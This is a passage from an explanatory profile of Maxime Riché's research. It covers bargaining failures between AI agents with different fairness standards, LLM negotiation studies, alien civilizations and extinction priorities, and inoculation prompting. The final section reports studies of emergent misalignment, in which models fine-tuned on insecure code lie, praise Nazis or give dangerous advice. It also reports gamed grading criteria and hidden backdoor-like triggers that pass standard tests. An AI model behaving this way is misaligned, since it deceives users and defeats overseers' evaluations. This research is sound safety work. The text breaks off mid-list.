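# Maxime Riché on AI conflict, cooperation and longtermist priorities

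## 2021 to 2024: bargaining between AI agents with different ideas of fairness

Maxime Riché is a researcher on the empirical team of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity that looks for ways to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale ("s-risks") from advanced AI. CLR's *Team* page describes his work as quantitative modelling and technical support on deep learning for research into cooperation between AI systems. His public writing, most of it with co-authors, began with cooperation between AI systems and has since extended to alien civilizations and the character of language models.

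The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) interest in conflict follows from its ethics. CLR says on its *About us* page that its main ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering and that it targets worst cases. In *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, the staff described conflict scenarios as a current focus. A war between very powerful AI systems could destroy much of what either side values, and it might end in something worse than extinction. Ordinary alignment work, which tries to make an AI system do what its overseers want, would not obviously prevent such a war, because two systems can each serve their owners faithfully and still miss a deal that both owners would have welcomed. Riché's first paper examines how this could happen between agents that are both willing to cooperate.

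### The problem with several fair outcomes

Riché wrote *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) with Julian Stastny, its lead author, and with Alexander Lyzhov, Johannes Treutlein, Allan Dafoe and Jesse Clifton. The paper starts from a gap in the research on agents that learn by playing games with each other. Most of that research used mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, and most of the games resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma. In such games, each player gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither does, and it is clear what cooperation would consist of.

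In many real disputes, all the parties want a deal but disagree about which one. Countries that would all prefer some climate treaty to none, for example, can still disagree about who should cut emissions by how much. To describe such disputes, the paper defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several outcomes that are both Pareto-optimal and equilibria, and over which the parties have opposed preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. It is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

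One way for the players to choose a deal is to use a *welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome for the group as a whole. The utilitarian function adds up the payoffs. The egalitarian function uses only the lowest payoff. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together what each player gains compared with having no deal. All three are impartial, meaning the score stays the same if the players swap places. Impartiality alone is enough to rule out some deals. If one possible deal pays the players 15 and 10 and another pays them 1 and 11, the second player may well prefer the second deal, but it isn't the better deal by any impartial standard.

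Impartiality also settles every symmetric game, meaning one where the players could swap any pair of payoffs. They can toss a fair coin that both can see, which is acceptable under every impartial standard. Impartiality does not always settle asymmetric games. The paper's example is a variant of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two agents must pick the same concert or get nothing. In outcome X both pick Bach, and in outcome Y both pick Stravinsky.

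| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Worse-off agent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (both Bach) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Y (both Stravinsky) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian picks X, the egalitarian picks Y, and someone who follows Nash tosses the coin, each on a respectable principle. Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for what results when developers independently train agents with inconsistent welfare functions.

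When the two agents play this game repeatedly, agent 1, which has learned to maximize the total, plays Bach. If its partner departs from Bach, agent 1 punishes it by continuing to play Bach, which leaves the partner with zero. Agent 2 has learned to protect the worse-off player and does the same with Stravinsky. They mismatch in the first round and get nothing. Each treats this as a breach by the other and punishes it by repeating its own move, so they get nothing in every later round either. If future rounds count for 4% less with each step, as in most of the paper's experiments, playing Bach together forever would be worth 100 to agent 1 and 25 to agent 2, and playing Stravinsky together forever would be worth 50 to each. Either agent would therefore have done better by giving in.

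This can happen even when neither agent is selfish. If the two standards are swapped, so that agent 1 is the egalitarian and agent 2 the utilitarian, each holds out for the concert that suits the *other* better, and they still get nothing.

### Experiments with trained agents

To test whether learning algorithms fall into this trap, the team used four environments. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, had a single cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, agents collect coins on a grid and lose points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems that the team built, the repeated concert game above and a new version of the Coin Game. The new version has a "Cooperation coin" that both agents must step on together and a "Disagreement coin" that only the agent of the matching colour can take. The agents' combined gain is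 highest if both always go for the Cooperation coin, but one agent then gains more than the other. Under a standard that favours equality, the agent with the smaller gain can take a Disagreement coin now and then without retaliation.

The team tested two kinds of learner. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adjusts an agent's behaviour while accounting for how this will affect what its partner learns next. It uses no welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and it switches to punishment when it detects that the partner has defected. Its inventors had defined cooperation as maximizing the agents' total reward, but Stastny and colleagues let it take any welfare function. They tried the total and an "inequity-averse" function that subtracts a penalty for the running gap between the two agents' rewards.

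They then paired agents from separate training runs, much as two companies' products might meet in the world. They treated no single standard of fairness as the right one, so they scored each result by whichever of the tested standards gave it the highest score. A score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one standard, and 0 means that bargaining broke down.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In both bargaining problems, scores dropped mildly when the agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA is the more informative case because no one had programmed any disagreement into it. In the concert game, some training runs settled on X and others on Y, and agents from different runs then failed when paired.

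The tit-for-tat agents failed in both games. In the concert game, they didn't treat the mismatch as defection and had no way of responding to it. They did worse in the new Coin Game, where they mistook a partner's fair-minded moves for defection and punished them.

### Agents that can change standards

A policy the paper calls *norm-adaptive* might address both failures. The paper defines a norm as a way of behaving, a rule for judging whether someone has departed from it, and a response to departures. A norm-adaptive agent has more than one norm and chooses between them based on what has happened so far.

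The team's version is deliberately simple. The agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the partner's behaviour fits some other welfare function, the agent draws again from its list. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes as before. The agent checks for honest disagreement first so that it doesn't punish a partner for having a different idea of fairness. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no entry in common.

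The paper gives exact scores for the new Coin Game:

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total only | Second agent accepts inequity-averse only | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 results from normative disagreement. It rises to 0.91 if the first agent becomes flexible and to 0.69 if only the second does.

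In the table, the same clash of standards with the seats exchanged scores 0.92, which is hardly a failure. The likely reason is that the game favours one seat. If the favoured agent is the one that cares about equality, it is ready to concede more than its partner asks for, so neither sees anything to punish. A difference in standards is therefore ruinous only in some arrangements, at least in this game. Flexibility can also lower the score. Against a partner that accepts only the total, a second agent with the same fixed standard scored 0.82 and a flexible one 0.69. Stastny and colleagues argue that widening the list should never leave either side worse off. That may be true once the agents have settled, but a flexible agent can start on the wrong standard and lose time finding the right one.

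The experiments are small, and the researchers chose the two standards by hand. They also discarded some runs, including those in which an agent trained to maximize the total learned the egalitarian outcome instead. These choices are reasonable for illustrating a mechanism, but the results don't show how often independently developed systems would clash in practice.

### Why flexibility doesn't settle it

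If one agent will accept either standard and its partner will accept only the inequity-averse one, they will always end up with the inequity-averse outcome. A developer who knows this has a reason to build a stubborn agent. If both developers build agents that insist on different standards, both agents get zero again.

Stastny and colleagues show that this problem isn't specific to their algorithm. In the concert game, suppose agent 1 insists on X while agent 2 insists on Y. Agent 1 can't get more than 2 per round, its payoff under Y, because otherwise it would gain by abandoning Y, and Y wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, agent 2 can't get more than 1, its payoff under X. So two agents that stick to their equilibrium policies can get at most 2 and 1, which is worse than agreeing on Y. A policy that reliably beats this limit against partners with other standards can't be an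 equilibrium policy, and a partner can then exploit it. Letting the agents talk to each other doesn't remove the limit.

Choosing how flexible to make an agent is, in effect, a higher-level bargaining problem. The paper allows for this with "higher-order norms", which are norms about resolving disagreements over norms, but people can disagree about those too.

The setting was also easier than a real negotiation because each agent knew the other's payoffs exactly. Real negotiators have reasons to misstate what they want, and an agent that adapts to its partner's apparent standard of fairness would be an obvious target for such deception.

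### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 agents were small networks or simple tables that learned a single game from scratch. The agents that negotiate today are mostly language models, which have learned many human conventions about fairness before they are trained to bargain. One might hope that this shared background would lead them to agree on what is fair.

They do have trouble in the same place. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas at least as cooperatively as a typical human. It reports the opposite for coordination games such as Bach or Stravinsky. Those models are old, and the gap between models is wide. In the repeated games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), every model coordinated better over the rounds, but by the end Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated, while Claude 3.5 coordinated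 almost perfectly.

But agents can coordinate for reasons unrelated to fairness. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test much like the 2021 pairings, with different models facing each other in a concert-type game. In one mode of play, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on the outcome that favoured the player in seat A, whichever model sat there. That outcome was also the first option on the list, so the models may just have been picking the first label. They avoided the zero payoff by following a convention that no welfare function recommends and that disadvantaged the player in seat B. Such a convention is also fragile, since two developers could list the options in different orders.

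When models can talk, they often default to an equal split. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had models divide resources between projects with different needs. Both agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds ended in a result the pair could have improved on. The agents seem to have used equality as a polite shortcut instead of asking what the other side needed. This is nearly the reverse of the 2021 failure, because the models share a standard but it poorly fits an asymmetric problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that self-interested models did poorly in the asymmetric settings of a bargaining task, and it proposes contracts that every agent can read and sign as one way to help them cooperate.

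So agreement alone is a weak measure of success. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) plotted the deals that models struck across 160 buying and selling tasks. Deals were efficient, meaning they left no joint gain unused, 21.2% of the time for Claude and 14.5% for GPT-5.4. Only about 8% of each model's deals were efficient and also fair to both sides.

The closest evidence on clashing standards comes from two studies of simulated traffic, in which language models bargain over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven cars. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) found agreement in at least 99% of cases when both sides were instructed to seek fairness. The rate fell to 54.81% in *Sharing the Road* (2026) when only the human-driven side had those instructions, and was about 84% when only the self-driving side had them. As in the 2021 Coin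 Game, it matters a good deal which side holds which standard. Knowledge about traffic didn't reliably help, and its effect depended on the agents' goals. When only the human-driven side sought fairness, removing that knowledge raised agreement from 54.81% to 70.37%. But these agents differed over whether to be fair or aggressive, whereas in the 2021 paper's harder case both agents are trying to be fair.

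*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives some evidence of where language models sit on the tradeoff between cooperating robustly and being open to exploitation. The models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, while humans made strategic concessions and agents built to maximize their own gain often refused offers. The three groups' totals could still look similar. A model that accepts most offers will rarely end up with nothing, but a stubborn partner could do very well against it.

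Some recent work can't show what happens when agents have different standards of fairness. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for playing social dilemmas. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro feedback on things like equality as well as reward made play 54% more efficient in one game. However, every agent in those games ran the same program, so they all had the same standard of fairness.

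### Propensity and capability

Whether an agent holds out or gives way is a matter of its *propensity* (what it tends to do) rather than its *capability* (what it is able to do). Riché discussed this distinction in two posts from a 2024 project on evaluating AI systems. In *A Taxonomy Of AI System Evaluations*, Riché, JaimeRV and colleagues (2024) sorted evaluations by what they measure, how they measure it and how people use the results. In *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, Riché, Raldua Veuthey and Gietz (2024) asked why propensities are harder to measure than capabilities. Both posts carry a warning that they are unfinished and that their authors weren't especially satisfied with them.

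A capability test usually has a right answer, but a test of honesty or cooperativeness requires someone to decide which behaviours count, and reasonable people will disagree. Testing these traits often means examining how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. Capability also affects the scores, because a model that learns more facts will say more true things even if it has become no more honest. Testers usually push capabilities to their limit but observe propensities under ordinary conditions, where small changes to the prompt can shift behaviour.

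The authors proposed game theory as a partial remedy. A tester could classify actions by their effects on other agents and count an action as power-seeking if it changes what others can do. They only sketched the idea, and Riché's later work on propensities focused instead on experiments on what language models learn in training.

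## 2025: alien civilizations and the value of preventing human extinction

In early 2025 Riché turned to the broader question of how much would be lost if humanity died out before it spread into space. Longtermists, who think effects on the far future matter most when choosing what to do now, have usually answered that nearly everything would be lost, because a civilization spread across many galaxies could contain vastly more good lives than Earth ever will. Riché (2025) questioned that answer in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*. He planned nine posts and published seven, writing in a personal capacity rather than for CLR.

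The argument concerns *space-faring civilizations*, which leave their home system and take control of cosmic resources. It rests on two hypotheses. The *saturation hypothesis* is that other civilizations would eventually take most of the resources that humanity's civilization would have taken. The *similarity hypothesis* is that humanity's civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. If both hold, little value is lost when humanity never becomes space-faring. Riché calls this combined claim the *existence neutrality hypothesis*.

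### How much others would recover

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, so the estimates come from models of how often planets produce space-faring civilizations and how fast those civilizations expand. Riché used two such models. Finnveden (2019) treated the steps from lifeless planet to civilization as ones that a planet passes or fails once, and made very conservative assumptions about how easily life begins. Cook (2022) included steps that take time, which gives planets that stay habitable longer a better chance of producing a civilization. Riché treats the first as the cautious estimate and the second as the best guess.

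Each model gives a range of possible worlds, from nearly empty to crowded. Reducing that range to a single number requires deciding how much each world should count, which depends on what a choice is supposed to affect. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by its effects. *Evidential decision theory* judges an act by what one should expect to be true if one does it, including how others who think the same way are likely to choose. Suppose an exact copy of you lives too far away for you to affect it, but will do whatever you do. A causal reasoner ignores the copy, and an evidential reasoner counts the results of both choices.

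If the universe is infinite, or large enough in the right way, such copies exist, and there are more of them in worlds where civilizations are common. Riché weights each world by its probability times the resources that depend on the decision there.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two worlds are equally likely. The empty one contains a single humanity, which would take 100 units of resources that nobody else would reach. The crowded one contains 1,000 copies of humanity, each of which would take 10 units, and neighbours would recover 90% of those if the copy died out. A causal reasoner has 100 units at stake in the first world and 10 in the second. Most of the expected loss is therefore in the empty world, and the reasoner expects neighbours to recover only about 8% of the total. An evidential reasoner has 100 units at stake in the first world and 10,000 in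 the second, and expects neighbours to recover about 89%.

The weight stops rising at roughly one civilization per reachable universe (the region humanity could ever reach). In more crowded worlds, each copy gets a smaller share, and fewer civilizations see a sky with no sign of others, as humans do.

With this weighting, other civilizations arrive first at 95% of what humanity could reach in Finnveden's central scenario. If humanity were absent, they would later recover 64% of the remaining 5%, which is humanity's actual share. Riché got a matching figure of 84% for Cook's model by measuring areas on a published graph. Both figures require counting the choices of exact copies. For a purely causal reasoner, Riché puts the recovered share at no more than 1% on Finnveden's estimates and no more than 50% on Cook's, and probably lower in both cases, so the saturation hypothesis mostly fails.

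So much depends on a contested question in decision theory. Riché thinks that even someone unsure between the two theories should lean towards the evidential answer, because a choice has far more at stake if it also settles what a huge number of copies do. He admits that this isn't fully rigorous. The argument also favours any theory with large enough stakes, however unlikely the theory is, and many people distrust such reasoning.

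Other considerations could change the 84% estimate. Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years, so another intelligent species might evolve here and take the resources instead. That would support the saturation hypothesis even for a causal reasoner. But stars would keep burning out until a later civilization arrived, and Riché roughly estimates that this lowers the 84% to 79%.

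### Whether others would do as well

The case for the similarity hypothesis starts from the *mediocrity principle*, the assumption that humanity is typical until there is evidence that it isn't. Riché argues that this evidence would have to be strong, because nobody can confidently predict what humans would do with a galaxy. Learning that humans differ from some alien species in one respect should therefore barely change the expected value of either civilization.

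He adds that space-faring civilizations are not a random sample of possible minds. Most resources go to those who expand early, and Riché describes their history as a series of races in which the winner takes nearly everything. Life based on carbon and water probably outpaces life based on other chemistries. It does best on planets that stay habitable for billions of years and are large enough to hold an atmosphere, but not so large that gravity keeps animals tiny. One species comes to dominate its planet, most likely a social, land-dwelling predator that learns well from its own kind. Within that species, some regions have better farmland and transport than others, and some states do more to reward science and trade. Technology companies then accumulate computing power, and a small number of people shape the first superintelligent AI systems. Riché suggests that on Earth this group might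 number between ten and 10,000 people.

Evolution may also push separate species towards similar values. Reciprocity and concern for reputation help cooperation survive wherever individuals deal with each other repeatedly, and any large society has to discourage free riders. Civilizations that are bad at cooperating are also more likely to destroy themselves before they spread into space.

This half of the argument is much weaker than the first. Riché writes that the post setting it out does not review the arguments against it, and its examples all come from humanity, the only civilization we have observed. The races select for speed and power, which are compatible with very different attitudes to, for example, animal suffering. Civilizations could also converge on cooperation without converging on values. The agents in the 2021 bargaining paper all learned to cooperate with their training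 partners but still learned incompatible ideas of fairness.

Riché collected earlier writers' considerations on both sides in the introduction to the series, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz expected human descendants to share more of our considered preferences than aliens would. Brian Tomasik thought humans were plausibly more compassionate than a random alien species, but worried that minds modelled on ours might contain more of what we recognize as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni weighed the historical widening of moral concern against factory farming and genocide. Riché concedes that the similarity hypothesis fails for someone who cares only about their own precise values and expects humanity to build AI that carries them out. He addresses his conclusions to impartial longtermists, who would not prefer a value just because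 humans hold it.

Riché speculatively guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity would, and he uses 90% to be on the safe side. He is very uncertain, giving a 50% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.05 and an 80% chance that it lies between 0.25 and 2.

### The 75% figure and what follows from it

Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.75. On these estimates, if humanity never becomes space-faring, alien civilizations would still produce about 75% of the value humanity would have produced.

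Riché put this into a simple model. Let S be the probability that humanity becomes space-faring. Let A stand for alignment, which here means that the resulting civilization pursues something close to ideal moral values and is able to achieve them, so it takes good governance as well as technical success. An aligned civilization is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0. If humanity produces no such civilization, aliens use the resources instead, and the result is worth C. The expected value of the future is then

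U = S · P(A|S) + (1 − S) · C, where C = 0.75 · P(A|S).

In the more optimistic of his two scenarios, the probability of alignment is 0.5. An aligned humanity always becomes space-faring, and a misaligned one does so half the time. S is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If humanity becomes space-faring, the probability that it is aligned is 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, and so C is 0.5.

Each unit of probability shifted by raising S is worth 0.67 if nobody else would use the resources. If aliens would use them, raising S replaces an alien future with a human one, so each unit is worth only 0.67 − 0.5, or 0.17. Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading becomes more valuable if aliens would use the resources, rising from 0 to 0.5 per unit, because it replaces a future worth 0 with an alien one worth 0.5.

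| What the effort changes | Value if nobody else uses the resources | Value if others recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the chance that humanity becomes space-faring | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keeps a misaligned AI from spreading | 0 | 0.50 |
| Raises the chance of alignment, given a space-faring humanity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splits effort equally between the first and third aims | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Improving alignment ranks first in both columns, so its rank doesn't depend on believing in aliens. Assuming they exist changes the size of its lead and which aim comes second. In the pessimistic scenario, where alignment has a 1% chance, its lead over the other two basic aims is enormous with or without aliens.

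These figures assume that equal effort changes each probability by an equal amount. Riché also ran a version in which probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change. In that version's optimistic scenario, restraining a misaligned AI was 56% as valuable as improving alignment. That looks too high, because the formula leaves out the 50% chance that there is a misaligned AI to restrain. Including this and a similar missing factor on the alignment side lowers the figure to about 38%.

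The 75% estimate is also less certain than it looks. With Finnveden's 64% in place of Cook's 84%, aliens would recover about 58% of the value. With Cook's figure, if aliens produced only a quarter as much value per unit as humanity, the low end of Riché's 80% range, they would recover 21%, and preventing extinction would keep most of its importance. If they produced twice as much, the high end, they would recover 168%, and human expansion would do net harm. When Riché published the estimate, he had spent about a hundred hours on each hypothesis and was seeking funding to study them properly.

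One of Riché's three practical conclusions is that longtermists should care much less about extinction risks from nuclear and biological weapons, though the ordinary reasons for not wanting billions of people to die still apply. This could affect how funders divide their budgets. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to work on risks from advanced AI.

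He also wants more work on what he calls "Plan B" AI safety, which prepares for the possibility that alignment fails. For instance, developers might train early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space, and remove that preference later if the systems turn out to accept correction.

Riché's last conclusion is that AI safety work in general should focus on getting alignment right *if* humanity becomes space-faring. Much of it aims instead at a future in which humanity both survives and gets alignment right. With this change of focus, some work on controlling early misaligned AI systems, or on preventing their misuse, might matter less. An early system could be able to destroy humanity but unable to survive on its own, because it can do intellectual work before it can replace human manual labour. Preventing that disaster saves humanity but does little to improve what humanity later builds.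 Riché says such work could even be harmful on balance, but considers this pretty unlikely.

### The March 2025 debate

Riché published several of the posts during a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited philosophers and forum users to debate the question in writing, and Riché asked the participants for the best arguments against his hypotheses.

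The organizers defined "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if an AI killed everyone but survived, that would not count. One voter in the *Discussion Thread* thought this definition so far from the ordinary meaning that they ignored it. Riché's series uses the organizers' definition. When another participant argued that improving the long-term future was too vague a goal to work on, Riché answered that AI alignment and AI governance are among the best ways to do so, and that they are not obviously harder than preventing AI misuse.

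Tyler John, an AI researcher and grant-maker, found the saturation hypothesis plausible if there are other agents in the region we can affect, but he rejected the similarity hypothesis. He argued that he has some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do, and that the best futures are far better than the middling ones. Riché replied that the similarity hypothesis compares how much value civilizations produce on average, regardless of who can influence them. John said he understood that, but meant that the human future could go many ways and that he could help steer it. This is a good reason to work on steering, which Riché also recommends, but it doesn't show that humanity will do better than average, since some aliens are presumably trying to steer their civilizations too.

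John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be similar to letting another civilization take over. Riché said releasing the AI would be strongly negative. An alien civilization, like humanity, still has some chance of aligning its AI with good values, and we should expect similar value from both unless we know of a relevant difference. A misaligned AI comes from a civilization that has already failed at alignment. In the model's optimistic scenario, the alien future is worth 0.5 and the misaligned one 0. Riché's answer depends on the assumption that misaligned AI creates no value, which some researchers dispute. He chose zero as a middle position between those who expect such systems to create some value and those who expect them to do harm.

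The philosopher William MacAskill was sympathetic, and said that alien civilizations had for some time been one of his reasons for favouring work on the quality of the future. He asked whether the argument could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that it couldn't on current estimates. A larger reduction would require a more crowded universe, for example one where intelligent life can arise around red dwarf stars, or good reason to think that another intelligent species would soon replace us on Earth. Even a tenfold reduction would not always be decisive, since one project can easily be ten times more tractable than another.

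MacAskill's other objection was harder to answer. If people's actions can raise or lower the value of humanity's future, he asked, which of those possible values should we assume for the aliens' future? Picking the one humanity happens to be heading for seems arbitrary. Riché answered that the choice matters little as long as the possible values differ by less than about 1%, and that larger differences might appear only once we are much surer of the effects of our actions, for example if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. But if everyone working together could change the value of the future by less than 1%, there would be little reason to prioritize that work. MacAskill suggested asking instead whether humanity's prospects look better or worse than those of a randomly chosen civilization. That approach seems better, and it allows for answers far from 90%.

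Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, pointed out that the model leaves out how civilizations that meet might help or harm each other, including through war. It counts only who ends up with which resources, so it excludes the kind of conflict that CLR was set up to prevent.

### The wider case for improving the future

In 2023 MacAskill suggested that it would be reasonable to put a 90% chance on alien civilizations settling the systems we would have settled, and to expect them to be about as valuable as ours. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect. In 2025 Riché attached estimates to the idea that aliens might replace us and worked out what they imply for particular kinds of work.

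Most of the case for improving the future doesn't involve aliens. At the symposium, MacAskill argued that governments and the public already have strong reasons to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, while hardly anyone is working on how to use resources outside the solar system. He also thought it more likely that institutions or values become permanently fixed this century than that intelligent life goes extinct. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, was less sure, because extinction is permanent while a change in values may fade unless something locks it in. His gut feeling was that extinction this century is at least as likely as such a lock-in. The worry that changes may fade applies equally to Riché's recommendations, since a better-aligned civilization has to stay that way for a very long time.

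Both cases also depend on how value grows with resources. Riché assumes classical total utilitarianism, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. MacAskill doubted that a flourishing society confined to the solar system would be worth less than 1/10²² as much as one that filled every reachable star. If he is right, the fate of distant galaxies matters much less than Riché assumes, whoever ends up with them.

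In a later comment on an argument comparing survival with flourishing, Riché objected to the premise that extinction leaves a future worth roughly zero. He wrote that the premise holds for a causal reasoner, but that on the evidential view other civilizations would still recover at least 84% of the resources. He guessed that accounting for this would add a lot of complexity without changing the conclusions much.

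## 2026: keeping undesired traits out of a language model's default behaviour

In 2025 and 2026 Riché returned to propensities with experiments on how language models acquire them. Developers often adapt a model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on examples of what they want. The model usually learns other things from these examples too. If well-documented code samples contain security holes, the model will learn to write both good documentation and insecure code. Removing the flawed samples works only if enough clean ones remain.

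### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning can have side effects much worse than anything in the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

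*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which Riché co-authored, proposes an easy remedy in which the developer asks for the undesired trait during training and stops asking afterwards. In the simplest test, the researchers rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Ordinarily, the model learns both habits and carries them over to unrelated questions. But when every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the researchers removed that instruction for the test, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to capitalize instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

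The likely reason is that training changes a model more when the examples differ from what it would have written anyway. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model would already answer in Spanish, so training does little to make it use Spanish when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The model still learns to use capitals because it would not have used them otherwise.

The same technique also sharply reduced emergent misalignment. Models told during training that they were "a malicious, evil assistant" became much less broadly misaligned on three datasets, while still learning the narrow behaviour in each. Nevan Wichers and colleagues developed the technique at the same time through Anthropic's fellows programme, and Anthropic has since used it to train its own models.

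### What a fixed prompt does by itself

Inoculation prompting can look more effective than it is. Riché and Warncke (2026) note in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that every inoculated training example contains the same words, which are then missing from the test. Suppose that all the examples are in French and begin with a fact about honey. They fit the rules "answer in French" and "answer in French after the fact about honey" equally well, so the model may learn some mixture of the two. It then answers in French less often when the honey fact is missing, even though honey has nothing to do with language.

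Riché and Warncke call this *conditionalization*. A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if it is substantially stronger when the pattern is present than under a range of prompts without it. Any fixed pattern can have this effect, and it can weaken every trait in the data, including the ones the developer wants. Inoculation is supposed to weaken only the undesired trait. An ordinary inoculation prompt can work in both ways at once, so a drop in the undesired trait doesn't show which effect caused it.

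To separate them, Riché and Warncke rebuilt seven setups from the two original inoculation papers. They compared the usual inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about Venus or a persona who designs perfume, and with sets of up to several thousand rephrasings of the same inoculation prompt. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

| Setup | Irrelevant prompts weaken some traits | Inoculation weakens the desired trait too | Rephrasing restores some of what was lost |
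|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming the stated grading criteria | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming problems (MBPP) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasion on the forum Change My View | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

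In the insecure-code setup, emergent misalignment fell significantly even when the model was trained under one bland prompt, its maker's default system prompt, and tested under another, "You are a helpful assistant." Tan and colleagues had found that a prompt unrelated to insecure code gave no protection against emergent misalignment, but one of Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts reduced it significantly. The two teams used different models and prompts, and the size of the effect evidently depends on such details.

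Rephrasing works because the model can no longer tie the traits to one fixed string. In the first setup, a single inoculation prompt had almost eliminated the desired trait, and using many rephrasings of it brought that trait back while the undesired trait stayed low. In most of the other setups, the undesired trait came back too. Rephrasing undid all of the reduction in emergent misalignment with insecure code, and most of it with gamed grading criteria.

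Riché and Warncke think some of the effect that rephrasing undoes may be real inoculation, because varied wording might also slow down the genuine effect. They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the published results, but they can't say how large a part. They also think that when inoculation prompting works well, most of the effect is genuine.

A different confound arises when the prompt calls for exactly the behaviour in the training data. If a model is trained on harmful medical advice with a prompt to give such advice, it may already behave as the examples do, so training barely changes it. It then stays well behaved only because it has learned almost nothing, which is no use to a developer who wanted it to learn something. In the insecure-code setup, the only one of the two inoculation prompts that worked had this flaw.

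The study has other weaknesses. Each plotted point comes from a single training run with one random seed, so some differences may be due to chance. The models were fairly weak, and many of the paired traits were related to each other. Two replications also failed, one because the programming setup produced no statistically significant emergent misalignment to suppress. In the other, which used a persuasion setup, the untrained model scored about 0.32, compared with about 0.08 in the original study by Wichers and colleagues, apparently because of small differences in prompting. Training therefore made the model less persuasive in Riché and Warncke's version but more persuasive in the original.

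A trait that has only become conditional may return in response to a cue, which researchers call a *backdoor*. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that prompts could bring out inoculated traits fairly easily. Dubiński and colleagues then showed that the problem affects several popular remedies. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate was 25% when the questions shared surface features with the code data. Inoculated models also passed the standard tests but misbehaved under some innocent prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that include reasoning, generally reduced the problem without removing it.

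### Inoculation adapters

To avoid leaving a trigger in the prompt, *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) supplies the undesired trait through a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that developers can train, freeze or detach separately from the rest of the model. Tan had proposed the idea, but early trials gave no positive results. Riché then led the project and did most of the work, with Vili Kohonen and Niels Warncke as the other co-authors.

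The method has three steps:

1. Train an *inoculation adapter* on examples that show only the undesired trait.
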